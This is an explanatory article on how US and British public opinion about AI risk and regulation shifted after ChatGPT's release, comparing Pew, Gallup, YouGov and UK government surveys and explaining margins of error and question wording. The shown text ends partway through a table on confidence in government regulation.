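# How public opinion on AI risk and regulation shifted after ChatGPT, 2022–2025

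## Opinion before ChatGPT and the rise in concern in 2023

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose, on 30 November 2022. Pollsters in the United States and Britain had already asked the public about artificial intelligence (AI), and several have kept asking the same questions, so their results show how views on AI's risks and regulation changed after the release. The main series come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, the polling companies Gallup and YouGov, and the British government.

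In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in late 2021 and 38% two weeks after ChatGPT came out. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed within two points of that in each yearly survey up to June 2026.

Before concern rose, most people thought little about AI. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023) reported in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* that 44% of American adults thought they did not regularly interact with AI. Only 30% could identify all six everyday uses of AI, such as spam filters and playlist recommendations, in a multiple-choice quiz. In Britain, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the government's unit for data and AI policy, asked people in the summer of 2022 to name the most important issues facing the country. In its report *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022),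 2% named the use of data and AI, compared with 57% who named the economy.

### How to read a trend

A trend question is one that a pollster repeats in the same words so that readers can compare answers from different dates. Small changes in the wording or the answer choices can shift a percentage even when opinion hasn't changed. Two pollsters who both ask about "concern" may therefore report quite different levels, so it is safer to compare one pollster's earlier and later results.

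The base of a survey question, meaning the people who were asked it, matters as much as the wording. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 131 Internet Topline* (2023), for instance, reports that 24% had used ChatGPT by July 2023. Pew asked only the 1,895 people who had heard at least a little about ChatGPT, so the share of all adults was lower. If the base changes between two surveys, the results can show a trend that didn't happen.

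Pew and YouGov also recruit respondents differently. Pew runs a probability panel, whose regular respondents it recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, so that nearly every adult has some chance of selection. It lends tablets to members without internet access. YouGov runs an opt-in panel, whose members signed up themselves, and it corrects the mix afterwards by giving some answers more weight than others. In YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023), a survey of 1,000 American adults, the weights ranged from 0.162 to 6.507, so one person's answer could count about forty times as much as another's. PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* repeats Pew's warning that opt-in samples may not resemble the wider population.

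Probability panels also have a weakness, because most people decline to take part. Pew puts its cumulative response rate at 3% to 4%, counting refusals at every stage from the first letter onwards. Opt-in panels can still track changes in opinion reasonably well if whatever is unusual about their members stays about the same between surveys, but they are worse at measuring the level of opinion at a given time.

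Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, describe the margin of error as the range within which the true answer likely falls. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains more exactly that, with a margin of 3 points at the usual 95% confidence level, 95 out of 100 repeats of the same survey should land within 3 points of the true figure. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin is at most about 1/√n. Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, calculates this as 5 points for 400 people and 3 points for 1,111.

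Weighting increases the margin of error. For Pew's summer 2023 sample of 11,201, the formula for a simple random sample would give a margin of 0.9 points, but Pew reports 1.4, the margin for a simple random sample of about 4,900. The calculation also assumes random selection, according to ABC News' *Sampling Error*, so YouGov's published margin (3.6 points for the survey above) is a rougher estimate than Pew's. Neither margin accounts for errors caused by poorly worded questions or by people who misreport what they think.

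A reader of trends wants the margin on a change, and this is larger than the margin on either survey. When two samples are independent, the variances of their estimates add. Margins of error are multiples of the square root of the variance, so they add in squares:

margin on the difference ≈ √(m₁² + m₂²)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the margins of the two surveys. If they are equal, the combined margin is 1.41 times either one. The US Census Bureau's guide *Comparing ACS Estimates* uses the formula as a test. If the change divided by the combined margin is above one, the two estimates differ by more than sampling chance would readily produce.

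Pew's figure rose 14 points, from 38% to 52%, about seven times the margin of error for the difference between the two surveys. Each survey had a margin of 1.4 points, so the margin for the difference is √(1.4² + 1.4²), or just under 2.0 points.

In the latest surveys in the same series, measured concern rose from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the second figure. New Space Economy's *What Do Americans Think About Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports 5,023 respondents for the 2025 survey, which implies a margin of at least 1.4 points. The combined margin is √(1.4² + 1.8²), or about 2.3 points, and probably a little more after allowing for weighting in 2025. The two-point rise is within that margin, so these two surveys cannot show whether concern increased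 that year.

### Pew's first three readings

In its question about whether people are concerned or excited about AI, Pew first tells respondents that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. It then asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel, and offers three answers: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The first two answers appear in random order, and the mixed answer always comes last.

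| Survey dates | Adults surveyed | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 36% | 10% |

The percentages come from Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), and the size of the first sample comes from its *AI and Human Enhancement*.

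Strictly, only the last two rows, for December 2022 and August 2023, show a trend, because only those surveys used identical wording. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and a year later it dropped "computer programs". The change hardly matters for concern, which barely moved between those two surveys. It matters somewhat more for excitement, which fell from 18% to 15%. That fall is probably larger than sampling chance would give, but it is impossible to tell how much of it came from the new wording and how much from a change of mood. Kennedy and colleagues described opinion in the two surveys as about the same, which seems fair.

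In that second interval, the share of Americans giving the mixed answer fell ten points and the share giving the excited answer fell five. Much of the shift was therefore away from ambivalence. Concerned Americans already outnumbered excited ones by more than two to one in 2022.

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023) makes it very unlikely that a change in the panel caused the rise. Pew invited every active member to both surveys, and of the 12,932 active members in the summer of 2023, only 571 had joined since December. Given how many people answered each survey, at least about 9,000 must have answered both, so the rise came overwhelmingly from people changing their answers. This overlap also means that the two samples were not independent, although the formula above assumes they were. People who were worried in December were presumably more likely than others to be worried in August,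 which would make the true margin of error on the change smaller than the 2.0 points the formula gives.

### The British tracker

The UK tracker, the Public Attitudes to Data and AI survey, had two waves before ChatGPT and one after it in this period. The research company Savanta ran it online for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Savanta selected respondents from the sample supplier Cint to fill quotas for age, sex, region, ethnicity and social grade, which makes the sample closer to an opt-in panel than to Pew's panel. It barred people who had answered the first wave from the second, so that nobody in the second had learned about the subject by taking the survey. The tracker therefore compared different people, unlike Pew, which followed largely the same ones.

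| | Nov–Dec 2021 | June–July 2022 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online respondents | 4,250 | 4,320 | 4,225 |
| Had heard of AI | 90% | 89% | 95% |
| Could explain it at least partly | 63% | 56% | 66% |
| Expected a negative impact on society | – | 20% | 25% |
| Expected a negative impact on job opportunities for people like them | – | 34% | 43% |
| Expected a positive impact on those opportunities | – | 33% | 22% |

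The 2021 percentages come from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022). The 2023 percentages and the sample sizes for all three waves come from the Centre's report on the third wave, *Public attitudes to data and AI*.

Awareness had little room to rise, and the six points it gained after 2022 took it close to everyone. The ability to explain AI is less straightforward. Set the third wave against the second, and ten points of new understanding appear in the year of ChatGPT. Set it against the first, and the gain is three. In between, seven points vanished within about six months, and it is hard to think of anything in early 2022 that made the British forget what AI was. The margin on a difference between two samples of this size is a little over 2 points, so sampling chance is a poor explanation too. The likelier one is that different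 quota samples vary by more than the formula allows, at least on a question where people grade their own knowledge. (In the first wave the Centre slipped an invented term, "neural turbines", into a list of technical words to see who would claim to understand it. Men, people under 45 and Londoners were among those more inclined to.)

The tracker asks people to score AI's overall impact on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), and counts 0 to 3 as negative. The first wave's report gives no such overall score. For the summer of 2022, the negative share is 21% in that year's report and 20% in the next one, because the earlier figure covers all 4,320 online respondents and the later one only the 3,838 who had heard of AI. Among those who had heard of AI, the negative share rose from 20% to 25%, while the share giving middle scores, 4 to 7, was 58% in both reports. The five-point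 rise is outside the nominal margin of error, but on its own it would be weak evidence of rising pessimism, since another answer in the survey had just moved seven points for no visible reason.

Answers about particular consequences strengthen the evidence that British opinion of AI became more negative between 2022 and 2023, most clearly about work. In 2022 people split evenly on whether AI would help or hurt the job opportunities of people like them. A year later, those who expected harm outnumbered those who expected benefit by almost two to one. Expectations also fell, though by less, for healthcare (from 57% positive to 51%), the ease of everyday tasks (59% to 52%) and how fairly society treats people (29% to 22%).

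Pew and the tracker use different kinds of questions, so Pew's 14-point shift and the tracker's five-point shift can't be compared directly to judge how strongly Americans reacted. Pew asks about a feeling and offers three answers. Respondents to the tracker give a forecast on an eleven-point scale, where they can move from 6 to 4 and still count as neutral.

Among British adults with very low digital familiarity who had heard of AI, the share expecting it to have a negative impact on society rose from 3% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. These figures come from a separate phone survey of about 200 adults with very low digital familiarity, which Savanta conducted because online surveys miss people who are rarely online. Respondents met this definition if, for at least three of five statements on such things as avoiding email and finding smartphones difficult, they agreed or did not do the activity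 in question.

These percentages come from small samples. In 2022, 64% of 200 people had heard of AI, or about 128 people. In 2023, 76% of 209 had, or about 159. The 3% in 2022 therefore represents about four respondents, and the 38% in 2023 about sixty. Even so, the 35-point change is far larger than the margin of error on the difference, which is at most about 12 points.

The starting figure is the bigger problem. In the same summer of 2022, 28% of the online respondents with low digital familiarity gave AI a negative score, so it would be odd if the telephone respondents, who were slightly less digitally engaged, had almost no misgivings. Some of them may have given the interviewer a neutral answer out of politeness, and 68% did choose the neutral band that year. The telephone sample's answers also changed a lot on questions unrelated to AI. The share who felt in control of their personal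 data rose from 19% to 35%, while the online share rose only from 29% to 35%. Pessimism very probably did grow among the digitally disengaged, but the 35-point rise is not a reliable measure of how much. The first wave can't be used as a check because Savanta did not weight the telephone answers that year, and the Centre advises against comparing them with later ones.

### Did ChatGPT cause the rise?

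Americans' concern about AI did not rise measurably right after ChatGPT's release. Pew conducted a survey in December 2022, 12 to 18 days after the release, and found concern one point higher than a year earlier, well within the margin of error.

This result is weaker than it sounds because many people had not yet encountered ChatGPT in mid-December. The survey is best treated as a last reading of opinion before ChatGPT became widely familiar. It provides a clean baseline for later changes but cannot show how the chatbot affected opinion once millions of people were using it or reading about it.

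Pew did not ask again for seven months, until 31 July 2023. In that time, OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly more capable model, on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three events drew heavy press coverage. With only one reading before them and one after, even very precise surveys could not show how much of the 14-point rise was due to ChatGPT, GPT-4, the warnings or the coverage. The causes are even harder to separate in the British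 data, because the interval between surveys, July 2022 to August 2023, also includes ChatGPT's release.

Changes in Pew's survey do not explain the rise in concern, because the wording of the question stayed the same between the two surveys and the panel did not change enough to matter. In Britain, at least, the shift was specific to AI rather than part of a more negative view of technology in general. Over the same year in which the tracker's respondents grew more pessimistic about AI, the share who agreed that collecting and analysing data is good for society rose from 39% to 44%.

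British survey answers offer a hint about which events affected opinion. Asked in August 2023 to choose up to three of AI's greatest risks, 45% of respondents picked job losses, 35% the loss of human creativity and problem-solving, and 34% humans losing control of AI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation thought that many people recognized existential risks probably because the story had been so visible in the preceding months. That may be right, but its report gives no earlier figure for comparison. Expectations about jobs did demonstrably worsen, and ChatGPT's ability to write passable letters and computer code seems at least as likely a cause as a statement about extinction. This evidence is only suggestive, because the open letter also raised the automation of jobs and newspapers ran both stories side by side.

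Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* says that the rise in concern "has taken place alongside growing public awareness." The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI went from 26% to 33%. But concern rose steeply both among people who had heard a lot and among those who had heard only a little, so growing awareness cannot be the whole explanation.

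The claim that ChatGPT caused the rise is therefore defensible only if "ChatGPT" stands for everything its success set off, including a faster race between companies and a public argument about where that race might lead. A more precise answer would require polls from within the seven-month gap, such as one in February 2023, before GPT-4, and one in early May, between the letter and the statement. An experiment could help by randomly showing some people the extinction warning and others a chatbot, but it would measure the effect of a few minutes' exposure, not seven months of headlines. Pew's overlapping panel also allows a comparison of how much concern rose among members who started using ChatGPT and among those who did not, though early users may have viewed AI differently before they tried it.

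## Concern from 2024 to 2026: where the surveys agree and differ

Pew's measure of concern jumped in 2023 and then leveled off, according to yearly figures in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). Over roughly the same period, worry fell and then rose in both Gallup's and YouGov's surveys.

Gallup's figures come from the Bentley-Gallup survey, which it runs every year with Bentley University. Respondents say whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the latest results. YouGov repeats two questions at irregular intervals. The extinction question is how concerned people are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The society question is whether the effects of AI on society will be positive or negative, on a five-point scale.

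| Question and answer counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited | 52% (Jul–Aug) | 51% | 50% (Jun) | 52% (Jun) |
| Bentley-Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% (Apr–May) | 31% | 39% |
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (Apr), 43% (Nov) | 39% (Mar), 36% (Nov–Dec) | 37% (Mar), 43% (Jun) | 45% (Mar–Apr) |
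| YouGov: effects of AI on society will be somewhat or very negative | – | 42% (Mar), 34% (Nov–Dec) | 40% (Mar), 41% (Apr), 47% (Jun) | 46% (Mar–Apr) |

The whole fall in the Bentley-Gallup series happened in its first year. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) put the harm figure at 31%, based on a survey of 5,835 members of a probability panel, and the figure was still 31% in 2025. With samples of that size, a drop of eight or nine points is far too large to be sampling error.

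YouGov's samples are smaller, mostly about 1,100 people, so the margin of error is about 4 points on each survey and nearly 6 on a change between surveys. On the extinction question, concern fell from 46% in April 2023, when YouGov asked twice within days, to 43% in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 39% the next March, and 36% in a late 2024 YouGov poll reported by MarketingProfs, a trade publication. Each of these drops is within the margin for a change, but the ten-point fall overall exceeds it. The rise from 37% to 43% within four months of 2025, reported in YouGov (2025), narrowly exceeds it too. The 45% in YouGov (2026) is not statistically different from the 46% in April 2023.

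In its June 2025 report, YouGov accurately described the negative share on the society question as rising steadily from 34% in December 2024. But the share had been 42% in March 2024, so starting from the low point in December makes the increase look steeper than the full series supports.

### Why the trends can differ

Surveys disagree less about the direction of public opinion on AI than they appear to, because their questions measure different things. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of the survey literature by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls the evidence on that direction mixed.

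The type of panel is a poor explanation for why the surveys differ. Gallup and Pew both run probability panels, yet Gallup's results dip and recover like those from YouGov's opt-in panel.

YouGov's own polls offer a better clue. YouGov also asks people to pick from a list all the words that describe how they feel about advances in AI. In March 2024, 49% picked "concerned", compared with 47% both a year later and in spring 2026. "Cautious" stayed at 54% in all three polls, while "skeptical" varied between 36% and 44% with no clear trend. In the same polls, concern about extinction went from 39% to 37% to 45%. So YouGov's results on feelings were nearly flat, much like Pew's, even though the same respondents' answers showed rising concern about extinction.

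Pew asks whether concern or excitement about AI is stronger, while Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, a judgment people can revise without feeling any differently. Someone who disliked the spread of AI in 2023 and decided a year later that its benefits roughly matched its harms would move from "more harm" to "equal" in Gallup's survey but give Pew the same answer. Pew's question also doesn't measure how strong the feeling is, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is badly frightened in 2026 would be counted the same way both times.

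The middle options also matter, mostly for the level of concern measured. In 2024, 56% of respondents chose Gallup's middle answer and 38% chose Pew's, which helps explain why Gallup's critical answer drew 31% and Pew's drew 51%. By 2026, Gallup's middle share had fallen to 52% and the share seeing more good than harm had fallen from 13% to 9%, so the critical share gained about equally from both. YouGov's extinction question has no middle option, though 18% said they were not sure in 2026.

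Age differences are the clearest sign that these questions measure different things. In April 2023, 60% of Americans under 30 told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. When Pew asked about AI in daily life that summer, 42% of those under 30 were more concerned than excited, compared with 61% of the oldest group. Adjusting for differences between the survey panels would not reverse the age pattern.

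The pollsters do agree that opinion has not become more favourable to AI. None of the four questions in the table shows a clear improvement between the first and latest surveys, and worry rose in Gallup's most recent results. Opinion also worsened in the Quinnipiac University Poll, a separate American series. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year.

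### What "how concerned" measures

A serious objection to the extinction question is that its wording, "How concerned are you about the possibility", mixes how likely people think extinction is with how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred might sensibly answer "very concerned", because that is a high risk of everyone dying. The answer is therefore weak evidence of whether the person expects extinction.

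YouGov partly tested this in April 2023. Its first poll, of 20,810 adults, asked about extinction after a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that these questions had primed people. In a second poll of 1,000, YouGov moved the leading material, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and asked how likely each was before asking about concern. It did not ask the concern question of the 10% who called extinction by AI impossible. The result was again 46%. A poll of 1,000 could have missed a shift of about three points, but there was no large priming effect.

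The share who thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end the human race, 44%, was almost the same as the share who were concerned about it. The two measures can differ much more for other threats. For example, 62% considered an act of God a likely cause of extinction, but only 42% were concerned about one. AI ranked fifth of the nine threats by concern and seventh by likelihood.

Naming a cause also seems to raise the figure. Earlier in the same poll, 43% said they were concerned about human extinction from any cause, but 66% then said they were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. YouGov interpreted this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it.

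Later polls by other organisations show how much the results depend on wording. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, in which 27% called extinction from AI likely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. These two figures and YouGov's 45% all come from the same year, and a headline could call any of them fear of extinction. Jain also found that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among those issues.

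For these reasons, the 45% is a bad estimate of how many Americans expect AI to kill everyone. The trend is less affected. Extinction was as bad a prospect in 2024 as in 2026, so if more people say they are concerned, either they think it is more likely or they think about it more. The survey question can't separate these two explanations, and the second may account for more of the increase.

### What Pew's flat total hides

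Pew's total has barely moved since 2023 because large changes in different age groups cancelled out. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Adults under 30 are about a fifth of American adults, so their 13-point rise in concern since 2023 adds between two and three points to the total. People aged 50 to 64, who are somewhat under a quarter of adults, went from the second-most worried age group to the least worried in three years, and their 12-point fall lowers the total by about as much.

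Pew's 2026 sample was 3,488 people, of whom perhaps 700 were under 30, so the 55% figure for that group has a margin of error of at least 4 points. The eight-point rise in the last year is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The changes since 2023 are more certain.

The membership of each age group also changed between 2023 and 2026. About a quarter of the under-30s in 2026 were too young to take part in 2023. To produce the new figure, 94% of these newcomers would have had to be concerned if everyone else in the group had stayed at 42%, so many young adults must have changed their minds. In the 50-to-64 group, people from a less worried generation replaced the oldest fifth, but that might explain only two or three points of the twelve-point fall.

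Gallup also found rising concern among young adults. The share of 18-to-29-year-olds who say AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of this group who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Among all adults, trust fell only from 31% to 27%, still slightly above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

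The fall among people aged 50 to 64 is harder to confirm. Gallup reports that negative views grew in every age group in its 2026 survey, but YouGov's results partly support Pew's. In March 2024, only 19% of Americans aged 45 and over expected AI's effect on society to be positive. In spring 2026, 25% of those aged 45 to 64 and 31% of those older did. Many people in late middle age may have grown used to AI in daily life without deciding that it does more good than harm, but no pollster has asked them directly.

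The gap in concern between the parties also closed. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021, but Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reported concern among 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, counting independents who lean towards each party. Republican concern had fallen nine points since 2023, while Democratic concern had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025.

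Since that convergence, Democrats appear to have become more worried about AI than Republicans. In YouGov's poll of spring 2026, 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected AI's effects on society to be negative. The gap was wider on a September question about risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. YouGov did not ask Pew's question, so these results can't show that Pew's party figures have separated again, but it would be surprising if they had not.

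### Jobs

Pew and Gallup both find that a large majority of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that this majority has grown. Mcclain and Park report for Pew that 71% expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup, which asks about the next 10 years, most recently found 79%, compared with 75% in 2023 and 2024 and 73% in 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% expect fewer job opportunities.

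Expectations of job losses also rose most among young adults. The share of people under 30 who expect fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years in Pew's surveys and from 62% to 75% in one year in Gallup's. This may explain much of their growing concern, since the two rose together, though neither pollster has shown that one caused the other. The two did not rise together in every age group. Among people aged 50 to 64, expectations of job losses edged up from 69% to 72% in Pew's surveys while general concern fell.

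American workers' concern about their own jobs has hardly changed. In July 2023, 35% told YouGov they were concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI. The figure stayed between 34% and 36% in four later polls, the last in spring 2026. In that last poll, however, 64% of all adults expected fewer jobs nationally.

YouGov's figures on workers' expectations for their own industries are erratic. The share expecting fewer jobs in their industry was 48% in August 2024, 31% in June 2025 and 41% in spring 2026. Each poll includes only about 500 people with jobs, so the margin of error on a change between polls is over 6 points, but both swings are larger than that. There is no obvious reason why workers would have become so much less worried about their industries in 2025, when the public was growing more negative about AI's effect on society. It would be unwise to draw conclusions from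 this series until there are more readings.

### The British tracker's fourth wave

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, formerly the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, ran the fourth wave of its UK tracker in July and August 2024 with 4,947 online respondents. The share expecting AI to have a positive impact on society was three times that of the year before, which at first sight suggests a large improvement.

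| Expected impact on society | August 2023 | July–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 14% (scores 8 to 10) | 43% (scores 6 to 10) |
| Neutral | 58% (scores 4 to 7) | 20% (score 5) |
| Negative | 25% (scores 0 to 3) | 33% (scores 0 to 4) |

A change in how the Centre grouped scores explains most of the difference between the 2023 and 2024 results, and possibly all of it. The Centre kept its 0-to-10 scale but regrouped the answers, which a footnote describes as a slight change. It counted a score of 6 as neutral in 2023 and as positive in 2024.

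The published figures allow a rough test of whether opinion changed between the two summers. If it did not, then 8% of people must have given a 4 in 2023 (33 minus 25), 20% a 5, and 29% a 6 or a 7 (43 minus 14). These add up to 57%, close to the 58% in the old neutral band. The results are therefore consistent with no change, but also with some movement in either direction. Distinguishing between these requires the share at each score in both years, and the Centre's wave-on-wave data tables are the natural place to look.

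Two smaller changes also prevent a strict comparison. The 2023 percentages cover only people who had heard of AI, while the 2024 percentages cover everyone, though this can't matter much because awareness was 96%. Respondents in 2024 also gave a second score, for AI's impact on them personally.

Answers unaffected by the regrouping suggest that little had changed. The share expecting AI to be good for healthcare was 52%, up from 51% a year earlier. When asked for one word to describe their feelings about AI, about 14% of those who gave a usable answer wrote "scary", compared with 12% in the Centre's 2023 survey and 9% in 2022. "Good" also rose, from under 2% to nearly 4%, so the mood may have become slightly more divided.

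The tracker's fourth wave appears to have been its last. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for the tracker, has since started a new survey and published the first results in July (DSIT, 2026). The new survey is better in most respects. DSIT drew addresses at random, offered paper questionnaires to people who would not answer online, and had 30,698 usable responses between November 2025 and March 2026. In that first year, 74% of adults were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate. But the new survey has only one reading so far, and its method and wording differ too much from the tracker's to treat it as a fifth wave.

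The remaining sources on British opinion after 2024 are commercial polls. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports rising worry in September 2026. YouGov published it during a week of prominent warnings about AI's risks, so some of that rise may not last.

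## Support for regulation from 2022 to 2026

Most people in Britain and the United States want AI regulated. British support appears to have grown since 2022, while American polls are harder to compare over time. Polls measure whether people want rules, whether they think the government is doing too little, and whether they trust it to regulate well. These measures can change independently, because someone can want strict rules and still expect the government to write bad ones.

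### The Ada-Turing survey

The best evidence of a trend in Britain comes from the Ada-Turing survey, which the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute have run twice. Both times, they asked which of several measures would make people more comfortable with the use of AI, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. The share choosing laws and regulations rose from 62% to 72%.

| | First wave | Second wave |
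|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | November–December 2022 | 25 October–24 November 2024 |
| Panel | Kantar Public Voice | NatCen Opinion Panel |
| Area | Great Britain | United Kingdom |
| Respondents | 4,010 | 3,513 |
| Uses of AI each person considered | 9 of 17 | all 8 |
| Measures listed | 7 | 8 |
| Chose laws and regulations | 62% | 72% |
| Chose procedures for appealing to a human | 59% | 65% |

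The first-wave figures come from *How do people feel about AI?* by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, and most of the second-wave figures come from an Ada Lovelace Institute report with the same title. The first wave began about two weeks before ChatGPT's release, so it mostly shows opinion before the chatbot became famous.

Sampling error can't explain the ten-point rise. The margin on the difference is about 2.1 points for simple random samples, and even if weighting doubled the variance, it would be only about 3.0 points. The full list of options in Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, confirms that the wording of the laws option did not change. Adding Northern Ireland made little difference. It supplied 156 of the 3,513 respondents, or 4%, so even if all of them had chosen laws and everyone else had stayed at 62%, the total would have reached only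 63.7%.

The change of panel is a more serious problem. Both are probability panels, but some answers moved between them in ways that are hard to believe. The share who had heard of AI being used to assess whether someone will repay a loan fell from 35% to 24%, and awareness of robotic care assistants fell from 32% to 24%. People are unlikely to have forgotten about these uses during two years of heavy news coverage of AI. The new panel, or small changes in the questionnaire, probably moved the answers. (Awareness of driverless cars and of AI in welfare assessments stayed within a point, so the problem did not affect every question.)

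People in the second wave also seem to have ticked more boxes in general. Both reports give figures for the same nine benefits of using AI to read cancer scans, assess loans and assess welfare claims. The share of people choosing each benefit rose by between 1 and 11 points, and by four or five on average, although people's overall ratings of how beneficial AI is stayed roughly level. If people also ticked more boxes in the question about regulation, that might account for about half of the ten-point rise. The six-point rise for appeal procedures fits this explanation, though people may also have wanted both regulation and appeal procedures more.

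Support for regulation probably grew, but by less than the headline figures suggest. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls its comparisons between the waves indicative, not conclusive. It reports that concern rose for all six uses of AI covered in both waves, while NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* excludes driverless cars, where concern rose only from 72% to 75%.

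The question also measures comfort, which is not quite the same as support. NatCen, the research organisation which ran the second wave, summarises the result as 72% supporting laws on AI. But someone already comfortable with AI might favour a law and leave the box unticked, and someone else might agree that a law would be reassuring without thinking it worth having. The polling company Public First asked a more direct question in March 2023. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 62% of its 2,000 British respondents supported a new government agency to regulate new AI models, similar to the one that regulates medicines.

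The apparent rise in support for an independent regulator in the Ada-Turing survey is best ignored. The share who thought such a regulator should be responsible for the safe use of AI was 41% in the first wave and 58% in the second, but people in the first wave could choose at most two organisations from the list. The second wave had almost certainly dropped that limit, since four of the options alone add up to more than 180%, and dropping it would have raised the share choosing any popular option.

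In Britain, support for regulation is high on both the left and the right. Sippy and colleagues found that 76% of the most left-wing third of respondents in the second wave chose laws and regulations, compared with 70% of the most right-wing third. The gap was a little wider between people with libertarian views (77%) and those with authoritarian views (67%). The scale behind these labels concerns obedience, punishment and social order, so a "libertarian" here does not necessarily dislike regulating companies. Most of these small differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, ethnicity, income and digital skills. Income and digital skills were more strongly related to people's answers than politics was.

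### Is the American government doing enough?

Pew has asked Americans whether they worry more that the government will go too far in regulating AI or that it will not go far enough. In 2023, Pew asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 67% of people who had heard of them worried that regulation would not go far enough. In 2024, it asked about AI in general, and 58% of all adults gave that answer. Because the two surveys asked different groups about different subjects, the lower figure in 2024 is not good evidence that demand for regulation fell.

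Either change could have moved the figure by several points. People who had never heard of ChatGPT in the summer of 2023 presumably had weaker views on technology policy than those who had, and chatbots were then the most talked-about kind of AI. So a majority worried about weak regulation in both years, but the two results can't show whether that worry grew or shrank.

In a 2026 Annenberg survey, run by university researchers, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little. The seven-point difference from Pew's 58% is not evidence that dissatisfaction rose, because the surveys asked different questions. Pew asked people to weigh two worries about what the government might do in future, while Annenberg asked them to judge what it had done so far. Someone could think the government had done too little and still fear that it would overreact later.

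In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety even if development slowed down, while 9% preferred speed. This is the most lopsided American result on the subject, and the question included a drawback of regulation, which most questions about regulation do not. But wanting to keep rules is a more modest position than wanting new ones, and some of the 80% may only have opposed removing protections they assumed already existed.

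In these American surveys, clear majorities favour safety rules, and clear majorities think or fear that the government will do too little. The results cannot be read as a trend, because each survey differs from the others in its questions, its respondents, or both.

### Confidence in government

Pew tracks public confidence over time. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

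| Little or no confidence in | 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The US government: all adults | 62% | 67% |
| – Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| – Democrats | 54% | 74% |
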